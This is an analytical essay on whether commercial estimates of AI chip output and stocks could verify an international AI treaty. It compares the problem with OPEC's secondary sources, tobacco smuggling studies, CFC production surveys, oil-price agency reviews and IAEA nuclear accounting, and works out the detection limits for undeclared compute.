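Two matching estimates confirm each other only if they rest on different evidence, which is difficult to establish from outside. Epoch AI, for example, compares Bloomberg's estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's revenue with shares that it calculated from Omdia's table of Hopper buyers:

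| Buyer | Bloomberg, August 2024 | Omdia, December 2024 | Bloomberg, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 18% | 19% |
| Meta | 10% | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| Amazon | 6% | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| Google | 7% | 6.3% | 5.6% |

Omdia's and Bloomberg's figures are similar partly because Epoch AI scaled Omdia's so that these four companies and Oracle together made up 45% of Nvidia's revenue, a total it chose to be consistent with Bloomberg's. The two sources can therefore be meaningfully compared only on how they divide revenue among the companies.

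Epoch AI describes the analysts' estimates as independent but doesn't explain how it knows. Bloomberg put Microsoft at 19% before Omdia's table appeared in the press, so it can't have taken that figure from the published table. It's less clear whether Bloomberg's estimates for Amazon and Google were independent. Bloomberg put Google ahead of Amazon in August, but reversed the order in January, after Omdia's table had put Amazon ahead. Bloomberg's analysts may have changed their minds because of new company accounts, or because they had seen the table. If one firm influenced the other, Epoch AI's average of the two rests on less evidence than it appears to.

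The estimates of Huawei's 2025 shipments raise the same question. SemiAnalysis's 805,000 and IDC's 812,000 differ by less than 1%. If each estimate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 10%, the two would be this close only about 5% of the time. That makes a link more plausible but doesn't prove one, since both firms may be more accurate than this calculation assumes. Analysts also made several estimates for that year, so it isn't surprising that two of them nearly matched. Bernstein and Mizuho, for example, both arrived at 700,000.

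The two firms could have reached similar numbers without having independent evidence. IDC's analysts could have read SemiAnalysis's earlier article, or both firms could have spoken to the same supplier. SemiAnalysis also sells its accelerator model to companies in the chip supply chain, so an employee at one of them could have repeated a number from the model to an IDC analyst, who would have recorded it as new evidence.

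IDC could largely rule out copying from the article, without naming any source, by showing an auditor a draft dated before the article appeared in September 2025. To rule out a shared source, someone would have to compare the two firms' contact lists, the records both firms have the strongest reason to protect.

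## When public bodies have relied on commercial figures

Public bodies have used private figures without seeing all the evidence behind them. OPEC, the association of oil-exporting countries, averages outside estimates to judge whether its members keep to their production limits. The only public series of EU-wide estimates of cigarette smuggling came from studies the tobacco industry funded. Makers of ozone-depleting gases gave their production figures to accountants, who published only the totals. In 2012, financial regulators set standards for the agencies that assess oil prices from private information.

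### OPEC's average of outside estimates

OPEC and its allies (OPEC+) limit how much crude oil each member may produce. KAPSARC's *OPEC Oil Production Data* (2018), a study from a Saudi research centre, reports that some governments keep their production figures confidential and that analysts consider many of the published ones unreliable. To judge compliance, OPEC therefore averages estimates from outside organisations, which it calls secondary sources. The energy newsletter MEES calls this average an "independent judge of output".

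In 2018 OPEC had six sources: four companies and two public agencies, the intergovernmental International Energy Agency (IEA) and the American government's Energy Information Administration (EIA). It has since dropped both agencies.

| Period | Public agencies | Commercial firms |
|---|---|---|
| Until March 2022 | IEA, EIA | Argus Media, Energy Intelligence, IHS Markit, S&P Global Platts |
| April 2022 to January 2025 | EIA | The same four, Rystad Energy, Wood Mackenzie |
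| From February 2025 | None | The same four, Wood Mackenzie, ESAI, Kpler, OilX |

OPEC+ stopped using the IEA's output estimates in March 2022. Argus Media quoted an unnamed OPEC+ source who accused the agency of compromising its analysis "to fit their narrative". The source also complained that the IEA often revised its figures and that they were far from those of other agencies. Another source objected to the IEA's political position. Earlier that month, the IEA's director had called OPEC+'s planned increase of 400,000 barrels a day "disappointing". The IEA responded by publishing its monthly estimates of OPEC+ output, MEES reported, so outsiders could still compare them with OPEC's average.

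The EIA's removal in 2025 came while President Trump was pressing OPEC to produce more oil. OPEC+ ministers said in a statement quoted by The BOE Report that they made the change after "thorough analysis" by OPEC's staff, and one OPEC+ source blamed shortcomings in what the EIA provided. The change took effect on 1 February, two days before the ministers' meeting, according to The Conclave's *OPEC drops U.S. EIA as a secondary source assessing oil production* (2025).

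In both years, the producers chose the organisations that would judge them. This matters because removing one source can change whether a country appears to comply. Suppose a country has a limit of 3 million barrels a day. Five sources estimate its output at exactly 3 million and a sixth at 3.3 million. The average is 3.05 million, so the country appears to be 50,000 barrels a day over its limit. If OPEC drops the sixth source, the country appears to comply without having cut its output.

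Firms also have reason to want to stay on the list. Energy Voice reported in 2022 that Rystad's chief executive said he was "very proud" of the firm's selection, and Energy Aspects (2025), which owns OilX, called its own selection a "prestigious recognition". If OPEC+ members think less of a source when its figures differ from the others, a firm with unusual but correct evidence may hesitate to publish it.

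Estimates that move towards each other make the average less reliable than it looks. If each of n estimates has a typical error σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then:

Error of the average = σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

If eight estimates each have an error of 5% and the errors are independent, their average has an error of 1.8%. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, that rises to 3.8%, and adding more sources would not bring it below 3.5%. One company supplied two of OPEC's seven estimates. S&P Global Commodity Insights noted in 2022 that it and IHS Markit, another source, were both part of S&P Global.

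The public can't inspect most of these methods. Wood Mackenzie told Energy Voice that OPEC selected it after a "due diligence process", so OPEC's staff may have seen more. Energy Aspects says it combines oil statistics with data from satellites and shipping. KAPSARC concluded that much of the sources' data can't be verified but that no more robust alternative exists. It also found that people often mistake OPEC's published averages for members' own data, although OPEC labels them clearly. For example, OPEC (2025) attributes its figure of 41.23 million barrels a day for OPEC+ in May 2025 to "available secondary sources".

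Some of the sources' figures differ from the members' because they measure different things. For June 2025, Platts estimated Saudi Arabia's crude production at 9.54 million barrels a day. S&P Global's *OPEC sees strong demand for its barrels* (2025) compares this with a figure for Saudi "supply to market", which counts oil sold or used at home and leaves out movements in and out of storage. A country that pumped 10 million barrels a day and stored 400,000 of them would have a supply to market of 9.6 million, so it could exceed its limit by one measure but not the other. A limit on AI chips would face the same problem if a state counted only the chips it had switched on and inspectors counted deliveries.

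OPEC's method can be applied to Huawei's 2025 output. The five totals from IDC, SemiAnalysis, Bernstein, Mizuho and the US Commerce Department average 643,000 chips. Without the Commerce Department's 200,000, the average is 754,000, or 17% higher. A government that suspected China would therefore have good reason to remove that source from the list, and China to keep it. The median (the middle value) is less sensitive to the removal, rising only 7.5%, from 700,000 to 752,500.

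But estimates are harder to average for chips than for oil. OPEC's sources all estimate crude oil in barrels a day, while the chip analysts count cards, packages, servers or trays. A treaty body would have to get the firms to agree on a unit and a list of products before it could usefully average their figures. Chip shipments are also harder to track, because a single aircraft can carry a large one, while much of the oil travels in tankers that satellites can follow.

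### Estimates of cigarette smuggling

In 2004 the European Union and the tobacco company Philip Morris International signed an agreement on cigarette smuggling. Under the agreement, the company paid the accounting firm KPMG to produce Project Star, a series of reports estimating how many illicit cigarettes Europeans smoked. The EU later had agreements with the four largest international tobacco companies.

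Researchers who tried to judge whether these agreements worked had little data besides KPMG's reports for the industry. *Assessment of the European Union's illicit trade agreements* describes those reports as the only public figures that tracked the EU's illicit trade over time. In May 2014 an official at the EU's anti-fraud office confirmed that there were no independent public data on the size of the illicit market or on the brands and origins of the cigarettes. Data on brands would have shown whether a company had kept its own products off the illegal market. The article concluded that a full evaluation was "almost impossible".

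Much of the industry's evidence on smuggling comes from empty-pack surveys. Workers collect discarded packs from streets and city bins and count how many are foreign or illegal, as *Measuring anomalies in cigarette sales using official data from Spanish provinces* explains. A foreign pack isn't necessarily a smuggled one, since travellers can legally bring some cigarettes home. The analyst therefore needs another estimate:

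Illicit share = (foreign and counterfeit packs − packs bought legally abroad) ÷ all packs collected

Suppose workers collect 1,000 packs and 150 are foreign or counterfeit. If travellers legally bought 50 of them, the illicit share is 10%. If they bought 100, it is 5%. Even with an accurate count of the 150 packs, the estimate would be twice as high as it should be if analysts assumed 50 legal purchases when there were 100. The sample can also be unrepresentative, because it leaves out packs that people throw away at home, and smokers in city centres may buy more foreign cigarettes than those elsewhere.

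*Assessment of the European Union's illicit trade agreements* reports that an outside review of KPMG's work praised the method but raised serious concerns about the accuracy of the data and how far they served the companies' interests. A good published method was not enough to make the result trustworthy, because readers could check the calculation without knowing whether the packs were a fair sample.

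Gallagher, Evans-Reeves and colleagues (2018), in *Tobacco industry data on illicit tobacco trade*, reviewed 35 assessments of smuggling data that the industry had funded, including data from outside the EU. They found that:

- 31 assessments argued that the industry's estimates were higher than independent ones
- 29 criticised how the industry's researchers collected data
- 22 criticised their analysis
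- 21 criticised how they presented the results

This is strong evidence of bias, but it doesn't give the size of the error. Several of the 31 assessments could concern the same industry report, so they can't be counted as separate tests. Tobacco-control researchers are also more likely than others to write such assessments. Inspectors could correct for a consistent error if they knew its size, but measuring it would require an independent estimate, which the EU lacked.

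The companies had a reason to prefer high numbers. According to *Illicit tobacco trade is 'booming'*, a leaked 2013 Philip Morris presentation showed that the company planned to use smuggling as an argument against plain cigarette packaging in the UK. It intended to spread the argument through opinion pieces and outsiders, including a retired police officer who was its consultant. A figure produced to track smuggling in the EU could therefore also support the company's case against plain packaging.

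The same risk exists for AI chips. Nvidia, for example, benefited when a high forecast of Huawei's output helped persuade American officials to allow H200 sales to China. There is no comparable evidence, however, that a company has paid for a biased count. SemiAnalysis and the investment banks have many customers with different interests, which partly protects them from pressure by any one customer. A treaty body should be more suspicious of an estimate that one interested company commissioned.

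Critics of the tobacco surveys have suggested taxing the companies and giving the money to independent experts, who would use established models. States could fund chip estimates in the same way, through a levy on chip makers that gave the makers no control over the research. The experts would still lack an equivalent of the empty-pack survey, because they couldn't collect working AI chips from the street as researchers collect discarded cigarette packs.

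### CFC producers and their accountants

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In the 1970s, scientists worried that these gases were damaging the ozone layer and needed to know how much the world was producing. The companies that made CFCs didn't want competitors to see their output, so they gave the figures to an accounting firm, Alexander Grant & Company, which published totals.

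For example, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade group, asked producers to take part in the survey for its *1980 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1981). Nineteen companies, mostly from North America, western Europe and Japan, returned their questionnaires directly to the accountants. The report names the companies and gives their combined output for every year since 1931, but not each company's output.

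The accountants kept the companies' answers confidential but did not audit them, and they state in a letter at the front that they "made no attempt to independently verify" the questionnaires. Each company also estimated its own margin of error. The accountants combined these estimates as if the errors were independent, which gave a margin of 1.3% for total production of CFC-11, one of the two gases. Twenty companies of equal size with independent errors of 5.8% each would produce the same margin, but if all 20 had understated their output by 5.8%, the total would be 5.8% too low.

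The report was weakest on producers outside the survey. The 1980 edition estimated most of their output by averaging the reporting companies' guesses. A year later, the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) used a different method, and the figures changed greatly. The table gives cumulative production to 1980, converted to thousands of tonnes.

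| Cumulative production to 1980 | CFC-11 | CFC-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting companies | 4,843 | 6,758 |
| Margin of error for those companies | ±62 | ±79 |
| Other countries, 1980 edition | 220 | 358 |
| Other countries, 1981 edition | 115 | 528 |

(The last two rows exclude India and Argentina, which the reports list separately.)

The estimate for other countries fell by 48% for CFC-11 and rose by 47% for CFC-12. Both changes were larger than the margin of error for all the reporting companies combined. A reader who saw only the 1.3% margin would have been far too confident in the world total.

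The new method relied on figures that the Soviet Union had published for 1968 to 1975, when its output grew by 18% a year. The 1981 edition assumed the same growth before and after those years, and assumed that the rest of eastern Europe produced 15% as much as the Soviet Union. On these assumptions, producers outside the survey made 22% of the world's CFC-12 in 1981, up from 6% in 1974. But if Soviet and eastern European growth had slowed to 5% after 1975, their output in 1981 would have been half the published estimate.

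The accountants entered zero for China. UNEP (1982), a paper submitted to the United Nations Environment Programme, acknowledged that China did make both gases, but nobody had a reasonable estimate of how much. A reader could easily take the zero to mean that China made none. A chip count should show missing data as missing, especially for a country whose chipmakers publish as little as Huawei does.

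Two other features would have limited the survey's use in enforcing a treaty. The only geographical breakdown in these editions was by hemisphere, with 96% of CFC-11 sales to 1980 in the north, so they could not show whether any one country was over a limit. In the 1981 edition, total sales since 1931 also equal total production to the last decimal place for both gases. Some output must have been in storage, so the companies or the accountants had probably counted all production as sold. Cambricon's annual report is more useful in this respect because it lists chips produced and chips sold separately.

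In response to a conference in Munich in December 1978, UNEP also asked all governments for their annual production of the two gases and its main uses. Companies' totals can be checked against governments' reports if both cover the same factories, although a government may simply pass on what its companies told it.

### How the survey lost its coverage

After governments agreed to phase out CFCs in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, major producers formed the Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study (AFEAS). AFEAS continued to publish production totals, and its *Production, sales and atmospheric release of fluorocarbons through 1995* (1997) covers nine gases, including some that replaced CFCs. The reporting companies' production of CFC-11 fell 97%, from 382,050 tonnes in 1987 to 9,900 tonnes in 2000.

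World production may not have fallen by the same amount. The table *Production and Atmospheric Release* labels the series "Reporting Companies only". AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production* gives the same figures without that label, under a heading that suggests they cover the whole world.

The survey probably lost coverage because its members stopped making CFCs before other producers did. Most members were based in industrialised countries. The United States, for example, ended production in 1996, while other countries had until 2010. As members closed their factories, a growing share of the remaining output came from companies that had never reported to the accountants. The totals could have been accurate for the members and still have missed most of the world's production.

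A voluntary count of AI chips could fail in the same way. If Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon reported their chips under a treaty and other makers didn't, the reported total would drop whenever production moved to those other makers, and the drop would look like compliance.

The accountants' method would also be harder to use for chips because the industry has so few producers. With 19 companies in a total, no company could work out a particular rival's output, but each of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory could subtract its own output from a total and learn the combined output of the other two. TSMC makes such a large share of advanced logic chips that even a world total would nearly reveal its production. The totals would have to go to the treaty body in confidence, and someone would have to audit them.

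The CFC reports did disclose how they estimated the amount still in use from production, which commercial chip firms mostly don't. In the 1980 edition, the chemical company Du Pont calculated that 648,000 tonnes of CFC-11, 13% of everything the reporting companies had made, had not yet escaped from foam, refrigerators and other products. This figure is similar to an installed base and depends on assumptions about how long products last and how quickly they leak.

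AFEAS later changed one of those assumptions. From 1994 it assumed that closed-cell foam, used for insulation, lost 3.66% of its remaining gas each year. This cut estimated emissions from the foam by 63%, from 107,000 tonnes in 1993 to 39,500 tonnes in 1994. According to the notes to the table, such a large change in one year is "unlikely to be real", although atmospheric measurements confirmed a decline over the mid-1990s. Without the notes, a reader might have taken the whole drop as real. Chip analysts who change their assumption about when old chips retire could produce a similar jump in their estimates.

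### Evidence from the atmosphere

CFC-11 remains in the air for decades, so scientists can estimate the world's emissions without any information from producers:

Emissions = change in the amount in the atmosphere + amount destroyed during the same period

Scientists measure concentrations at remote sites and estimate the second term from how long the gas survives. If the concentration falls more slowly than expected, somebody is releasing more gas.

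Scientists discovered a violation of the Montreal Protocol by comparing emissions with reported production. Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006. But between 2014 and 2016, emissions were 25% higher than the 2002 to 2012 average, according to a 2018 study in *Nature* described by the trade publication Cooling Post. The increase was about 13,000 tonnes a year, more than the AFEAS companies together had made in 2000. The researchers concluded that the most likely source was new, unreported production.

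The study appeared about five years after the increase began in 2013. Finding the source took longer, because measurements from remote sites show that world emissions have risen but give little information about where the gas came from. In 2019 researchers traced a significant part of the increase to eastern China, according to Cooling Post. Emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019.

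Old foam and equipment were also still leaking CFC-11, and the Scientific Assessment Panel's *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (2021) covers both these "banks" and the new emissions. Scientists were more certain about the change in emissions than about the total. The standard error was about 6,000 tonnes for the fall in 2019, and about 10,000 tonnes for that year's total of 52,000. An unreported source of 13,000 tonnes would have been difficult to identify from one year's total alone, and easier to identify from a sustained rise.

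Countries' reports failed to show the violation. The industry survey was not at fault, because its CFC-11 series here ends in 2000, but better accounting by the AFEAS companies would not have exposed the violation either. The producers responsible were concealing their output, though they could not control the evidence in the atmosphere.

AI chips leave no such worldwide trace. The nearest substitutes are the electricity they use and the heat they give off, which inspectors have to measure site by site. A chip in storage uses no electricity and gives off no heat. Inspectors therefore need an accurate production count more than the ozone scientists did. They can measure chips directly, as nuclear inspectors measure nuclear material, only if they know where the chips are.

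### Outside reviews of oil-price agencies

Many contracts for buying oil refer to a price published by a company such as Platts, Argus or ICIS. These price reporting agencies collect information about trades, much of it private, and use it to judge what a barrel was worth that day. A wrong price can move a lot of money between buyers and sellers, and a trader may profit by giving an agency false information.

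The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of financial regulators, responded with IOSCO's *Principles for Oil Price Reporting Agencies* (2012). The principles apply to prices that regulated derivatives refer to. According to CMS's *IOSCO* (2012), a summary by a law firm, they expect agencies to:

- explain their methods in enough detail for others to understand how they produce prices
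- tell users how they will announce changes to those methods
- control the quality of the market data they receive and how their staff evaluate it
- have policies to prevent conflicts of interest

An agency can do all of this without publishing the trades or naming the traders. In October 2013, for example, ICIS released a report describing how it set its main crude oil prices. The accounting firm PwC reviewed this description, and ICIS published PwC's findings with it. ICIS's managing director called the report evidence that the company had applied all of IOSCO's principles.

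Such a review can establish whether an agency has a written method, follows it and manages conflicts of interest, but not whether a particular price was right. If three traders give an agency the same misleading information and its staff process it correctly, the agency could pass the review and still publish a wrong price. An agency can also follow every rule and still have weak evidence, for example if it learns of only two trades in a day.

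Regulators recognised this problem. Their first follow-up, IOSCO (2014), has a chapter on the outside reviews. They found good progress but wanted more monitoring of the quality and quantity of information that agencies receive, according to FindKnowDo's *IOSCO Reviews Implementation of PRA Principles*. Regulators carried out a second follow-up with the IEA, OPEC and the International Energy Forum, described in IOSCO's *Implementation of the Principles for Oil Price Reporting Agencies*. The four organisations then decided they need not repeat the exercise every year but would keep monitoring the agencies, Barrington reported for Reuters.

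Some critics thought from the start that voluntary standards were too weak. Liz Bossley, who ran an energy consultancy, argued that the agencies were "too important not to be" regulated by governments, according to *Oil price reporting agencies' principles won't deter manipulation, say critics*. IOSCO had concluded that hasty regulation was unnecessary.

Platts and Argus also supply production estimates to OPEC, but the principles cover their prices, not those estimates. A successful review of an agency's crude oil prices therefore gives little information about how it estimates Saudi output. For the same reason, a treaty body that wanted assurance about a firm's chip counts would need a review of those counts specifically, not of the firm in general.

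A similar review of a chip-research firm could check whether its analysts used the same definition of a chip every quarter, recorded their reasons for overriding a supplier's figure, and kept their share trading separate from their research. It could also clear up some confusion about published estimates. If Omdia had to publish its definitions, readers would know which chips its disputed count for Meta included.

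The review would help much less with Morgan Stanley's estimate of B300 output. A reviewer could confirm that the bank had multiplied correctly and that someone in the supply chain had given it the wafer figure. To check the figure itself, the reviewer would need TSMC's records, and IOSCO's approach leaves such records with the companies that own them.

Unlike oil-price reviews, reviews of chip counts would also need to compare old estimates with numbers that companies later disclosed. Epoch AI's first estimate for Trainium2 was far too high, but a review of its procedures might have found nothing wrong. A reviewer with access to a commercial firm's old forecasts could calculate their average error and publish only that number.

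## How large a violation the estimates could reveal

A treaty body that knew the typical error of an estimate could calculate the smallest violation that the estimate would reliably reveal. Nuclear inspectors have worked this way since the 1970s. Nobody can measure the plutonium in a large factory exactly, so some of it nearly always seems to be missing, and inspectors have to decide how large an apparent loss suggests a violation.

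### The balance used for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, divides nuclear sites into accounting areas. For each area, it compares two successive stocktakings:

Unexplained difference = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If the area holds separate items that inspectors can count, the difference should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation. For powders, liquids and gases, the difference is rarely zero because every measurement has an error. Inspectors therefore compare the difference with its standard error, calculated by combining the errors of all four terms. The IAEA's 2022 glossary lists the standard errors the agency expects for different plants, as a share of the material, from 0.2% for uranium enrichment to 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for a separate waste store.

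A treaty body that could count AI chips individually would expect no difference between the recorded number and its count. If it relied on commercial estimates, it would have to allow for measurement error, as nuclear inspectors do for bulk material such as powder. The estimates that have been checked against companies' disclosures were off by about 1% to 79%, and Epoch AI's estimate for Blackwell was off by 15%. Most nuclear plants measure their material with much smaller errors.

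A large standard error also makes cheating easier to hide. The IAEA glossary describes an operator who removes material, records the lower stock truthfully and hopes that inspectors will attribute the shortfall to measurement error. The operator can reduce the unexplained shortfall by overstating how much material it discarded as waste. A state could likewise overstate how many of its chips had broken, unless inspectors watched the broken chips being destroyed.

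### From standard error to detection limit

Suppose that errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If nothing is missing, the measured difference will exceed 1.645 standard errors only 5% of the time, so an inspector who raises the alarm at that point will have a false-alarm rate of 5%. But a real shortfall of exactly that size would set off the alarm only half the time, because the measurement is as likely to come out too low as too high. To set it off 95% of the time, the shortfall has to be larger by another 1.645 standard errors:

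Detection limit = (1.645 + 1.645) × standard error = 3.29 × standard error

Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, explains that the IAEA once used this rule to set goals that inspectors could meet. He cites a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan. With a 1% error and one stocktaking a year, the detection limit was 246 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA's goal was to detect the loss of 8 kilograms, roughly what it takes to make a bomb. Enough plutonium for 30 bombs could have disappeared before inspectors were 95% likely to notice. The IAEA later dropped the rule, and Lyman suspects it may have done so to hide how weak the method was.

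The body running the test chooses the false-alarm rate. The IAEA generally sets it low, at around 1%, to avoid needless investigations, and at that rate the detection limit rises to 3.97 standard errors. Lyman would accept more false alarms to have a better chance of catching a real loss, as passengers do at airport security. Under an AI treaty, each false alarm would put an innocent state under suspicion. If a body tested 20 honest states a year, a 5% rate would produce an average of one false alarm a year, and a 1% rate would produce one every five years. The examples below use 5%.

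### The world's stock

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that every state has joined the treaty and that the world's stock is 20 million H100-equivalents, which is Epoch AI's estimate of all sales to the end of 2025. If the standard error is 10%, or 2 million, then:

Alarm threshold = 1.645 × 2 million = 3.3 million

Detection limit = 3.29 × 2 million = 6.6 million

States could leave almost a third of the world's computing capacity out of their declarations before the treaty body had a 95% chance of noticing. That is more than the combined capacity of the five leading AI developers, which Epoch AI's median estimates put at 6.1 million H100-equivalents.

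If the treaty covered only chips in service, the error would be larger. Uncertainty about installation times alone was about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than the alarm threshold.

The limit also rises as the stock grows. Epoch AI expects the world's computing capacity to grow about as fast in 2026 as in 2025, when it roughly tripled. With a stock of 60 million and the same 10% error, the detection limit would be 20 million, as much as the whole world had bought a year earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted in 2025, argues that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. By that standard, an estimate with a constant percentage error becomes less useful as the stock grows.

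### One country's imports and stock

The numbers are smaller for a single country, but a smaller violation would also matter. Analysts know less about where chips go than about how many are made, so the standard error for a country's imports could be 20%. If the country imports a million H100-equivalents in a year, that error is 200,000, the alarm threshold is 330,000 and the detection limit is 660,000, two thirds of the year's imports. Even with a 10% error, the detection limit would be 330,000.

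Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 280,000 H100-equivalents of capacity into China in 2025. If China failed to declare that amount, a test with a 20% error would flag the omission only 40% of the time.

To check a limit on a country's total capacity, inspectors would need the full balance. This example assumes that they can count the closing stock exactly at the sites the country has declared:

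| Term | H100-equivalents | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 2 million | 200,000 |
| Imports | 1 million | 200,000 |
| Retired chips | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Closing stock, if nothing is hidden | 2.8 million | 0 |

If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(200,000² + 200,000² + 100,000²) = 300,000

The detection limit is therefore about 990,000, or 35% of what the country should have. If inspectors had also counted the opening stock, the limit would fall to 740,000. If they had checked every retired chip as well, the limit would be 660,000, and the only remaining error would be in the import figure.

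A state could hide chips gradually, for example by leaving 200,000 H100-equivalents out of its import declaration every year for five years. In any one year, the import test has a 26% chance of detecting the omission. If the yearly errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a test of the five-year total has a 72% chance. But an analyst who uses the wrong average price one year will probably use it again the next. If the error is the same every year, the total error grows as fast as the hidden stock, and the chance after five years is still 26%. The IAEA glossary similarly notes that repeating a measurement with a faulty instrument does not reduce an error that is always the same.

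### A hidden cluster

The next table shows how often each test would raise the alarm if a state hid capacity equal to that of various real data centres. The sizes of Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 are from Epoch AI's newsletter, and the Colossus 2 figure is SpaceXAI's target after expansion. The national test uses the balance above, which has a standard error of 300,000.

| Hidden capacity | H100-equivalents | World test | National test |
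|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| Small cluster | 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| Large cluster | 100,000 | 6% | 9% |
| Colossus 1 | 300,000 | 7% | 26% |
| New Carlisle, October 2026 | 818,000 | 11% | 86% |
| Colossus 2, planned | 1.4 million | 17% | over 99% |

The world test would almost never detect one hidden cluster, even one the size of today's largest. The national test would probably detect a site the size of New Carlisle, but inspectors could find a site that large from satellite images anyway.

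The draft agreement is concerned with much smaller clusters. It would require monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, and it would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calculates how quickly clusters of different sizes would reach the ban:

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
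|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | 2 years |

These times are for chips running at their full rated speed. Real training is slower, but even at half speed 1,000 H100s would take less than a month. The 6.6 million H100-equivalents that could go missing from the world's stock would make up 6,600 clusters of that size.

Better estimates would not close this gap. The standard error would have to be below 0.46% to reliably detect a hidden Colossus 1 within a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents. The IAEA expects an error of 0.5% at factories that make plutonium fuel, where staff weigh the material and analyse it in laboratories. The error would have to be 0.0015% to detect 1,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than a hundredth of the lowest figure on the IAEA's list.

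The draft rates supply-chain tracking as "very useful" for checking other countries' clusters, down to the smallest it covers. The tracking it describes uses sales records from chip makers, server builders and distributors. Unlike a commercial total, these records name the buyer of each batch.

### Why averaging helps less than expected

A treaty body might try to reduce the error by averaging several firms' estimates. If four estimates each have a standard error of 20% and the errors are independent, the average has an error of 10%. But analysts who share sources probably make correlated errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula for averaging OPEC's sources gives:

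20% × √(1/4 + 3/4 × 0.5) = 15.8%

The four estimates then give no more information than 1.6 independent ones. The table shows how this affects the detection limit for a stock of 20 million.

| Estimates | Standard error | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 13.2 million |
| Four, correlated | 15.8% | 10.4 million |
| Five, correlated | 15.5% | 10.2 million |
| Any number, correlated | at least 14.1% | at least 9.3 million |
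| Four correlated and one independent | 12.4% | 8.2 million |
| Four independent | 10% | 6.6 million |

A fifth estimate from the same circle of analysts would lower the limit by about 200,000. An equally inaccurate estimate based on different evidence, such as electricity consumption, would lower it by more than two million if the treaty body weighted each source by its accuracy. Money would therefore be better spent on a new kind of evidence than on another subscription.

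The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and inspectors could not measure the true value from the estimates alone, because a shared error does not make the estimates differ from one another. In this example, the four estimates would typically differ as if each had an error of 14%, not 20%. An inspector who assumed they were independent would halve the 14% to account for averaging four estimates and conclude that the average had an error of 7%, less than half the true figure. If there were no violation, an alarm set on that basis would still go off about 23% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

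### Violations that are large enough

A reasonably good estimate could reveal that a country had declared only half its chips. If the estimate's standard error is 15% of the stock, the undeclared half equals about 3.3 standard errors. For example, if a country had 3 million H100-equivalents and declared 1.5 million, such an estimate would flag the discrepancy about 95% of the time.

The 95% chance of detection assumes the estimate isn't consistently too low. If it were 16% too low on average, like the count of Cambricon's chips based on market prices, the chance would fall to 73%. The error may also be larger than 15% for the countries that matter most. ChinaTalk considers its own total for China accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

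The estimates could also reveal a large undeclared production line if it used parts from suppliers that the state did not control. Analysts who count the output of known factories would miss a secret one, but they might notice that some memory was unaccounted for. Suppose foreign companies sold a country 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a year, and the estimate of those sales had an error of 10%. The detection limit would be 3.3 million stacks, enough for about 410,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. That is more than 60% of the number SemiAnalysis estimated for 2025, so a line a tenth of that size would go unnoticed. Estimates of high-bandwidth memory sales would also miss any line making chips with ordinary memory, which the Ascend 950PR probably uses.

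### After the alarm

Even a correct alarm can take years to resolve. Lyman describes a plutonium fuel factory at Tokaimura in Japan, where the unexplained difference had grown to about 69 kilograms by 1994. Much of it was probably powder stuck inside the equipment. But the instrument that measured this powder had an error of about 15%, so inspectors could not rule out that a bomb's worth had been stolen. The operator refused to cut the equipment open until the Nuclear Control Institute, a research group in Washington, made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing the equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the difference was below 10 kilograms.

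At the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. The plant's accounts gave the first sign of trouble in March 2005, before any safety instrument did, but by then the leak was eight months old. Staff needed another month to confirm it.

In both cases, people could search a known building for the missing plutonium. After an alarm based on a commercial estimate, inspectors would not know which building to search, or even whether the missing chips existed. They would first have to ask the research firm whether it had made a mistake.

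## Whether a treaty body could act on figures it cannot inspect

If a research firm refused to explain a disputed figure, or could not explain it without exposing a source, the treaty body could still use the figure for some purposes. How much the body would need to know about the firm's method depends on whether it wanted to question a state, check a declaration, set a quota or accuse a state of a breach. It would need to know little to ask a question, but nearly everything to make an accusation.

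### Asking questions and choosing inspections

A commercial estimate that a treaty body cannot inspect would be good enough to prompt a question to a state, since a mistaken question does little harm, but the body would need to know which products the firm had counted, in what unit and for what period. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a draft treaty that gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge another state's concern and five days to explain itself. IDC's count of Nvidia cards in China would not be good enough to start that exchange, because it reached the press without a list of models.

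Inspections are a more serious step, and the draft allows up to 20 "challenge inspections" a year in each country, with 24 hours' notice before a visit to a suspected site. Each requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities". A national chip total doesn't identify a site, so a satellite analyst, an intelligence agency or a whistleblower would have to supply the location. The draft's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would also have to approve each inspection by consensus. Read literally, the consensus rule lets either country block an inspection on its own territory, however good the evidence.

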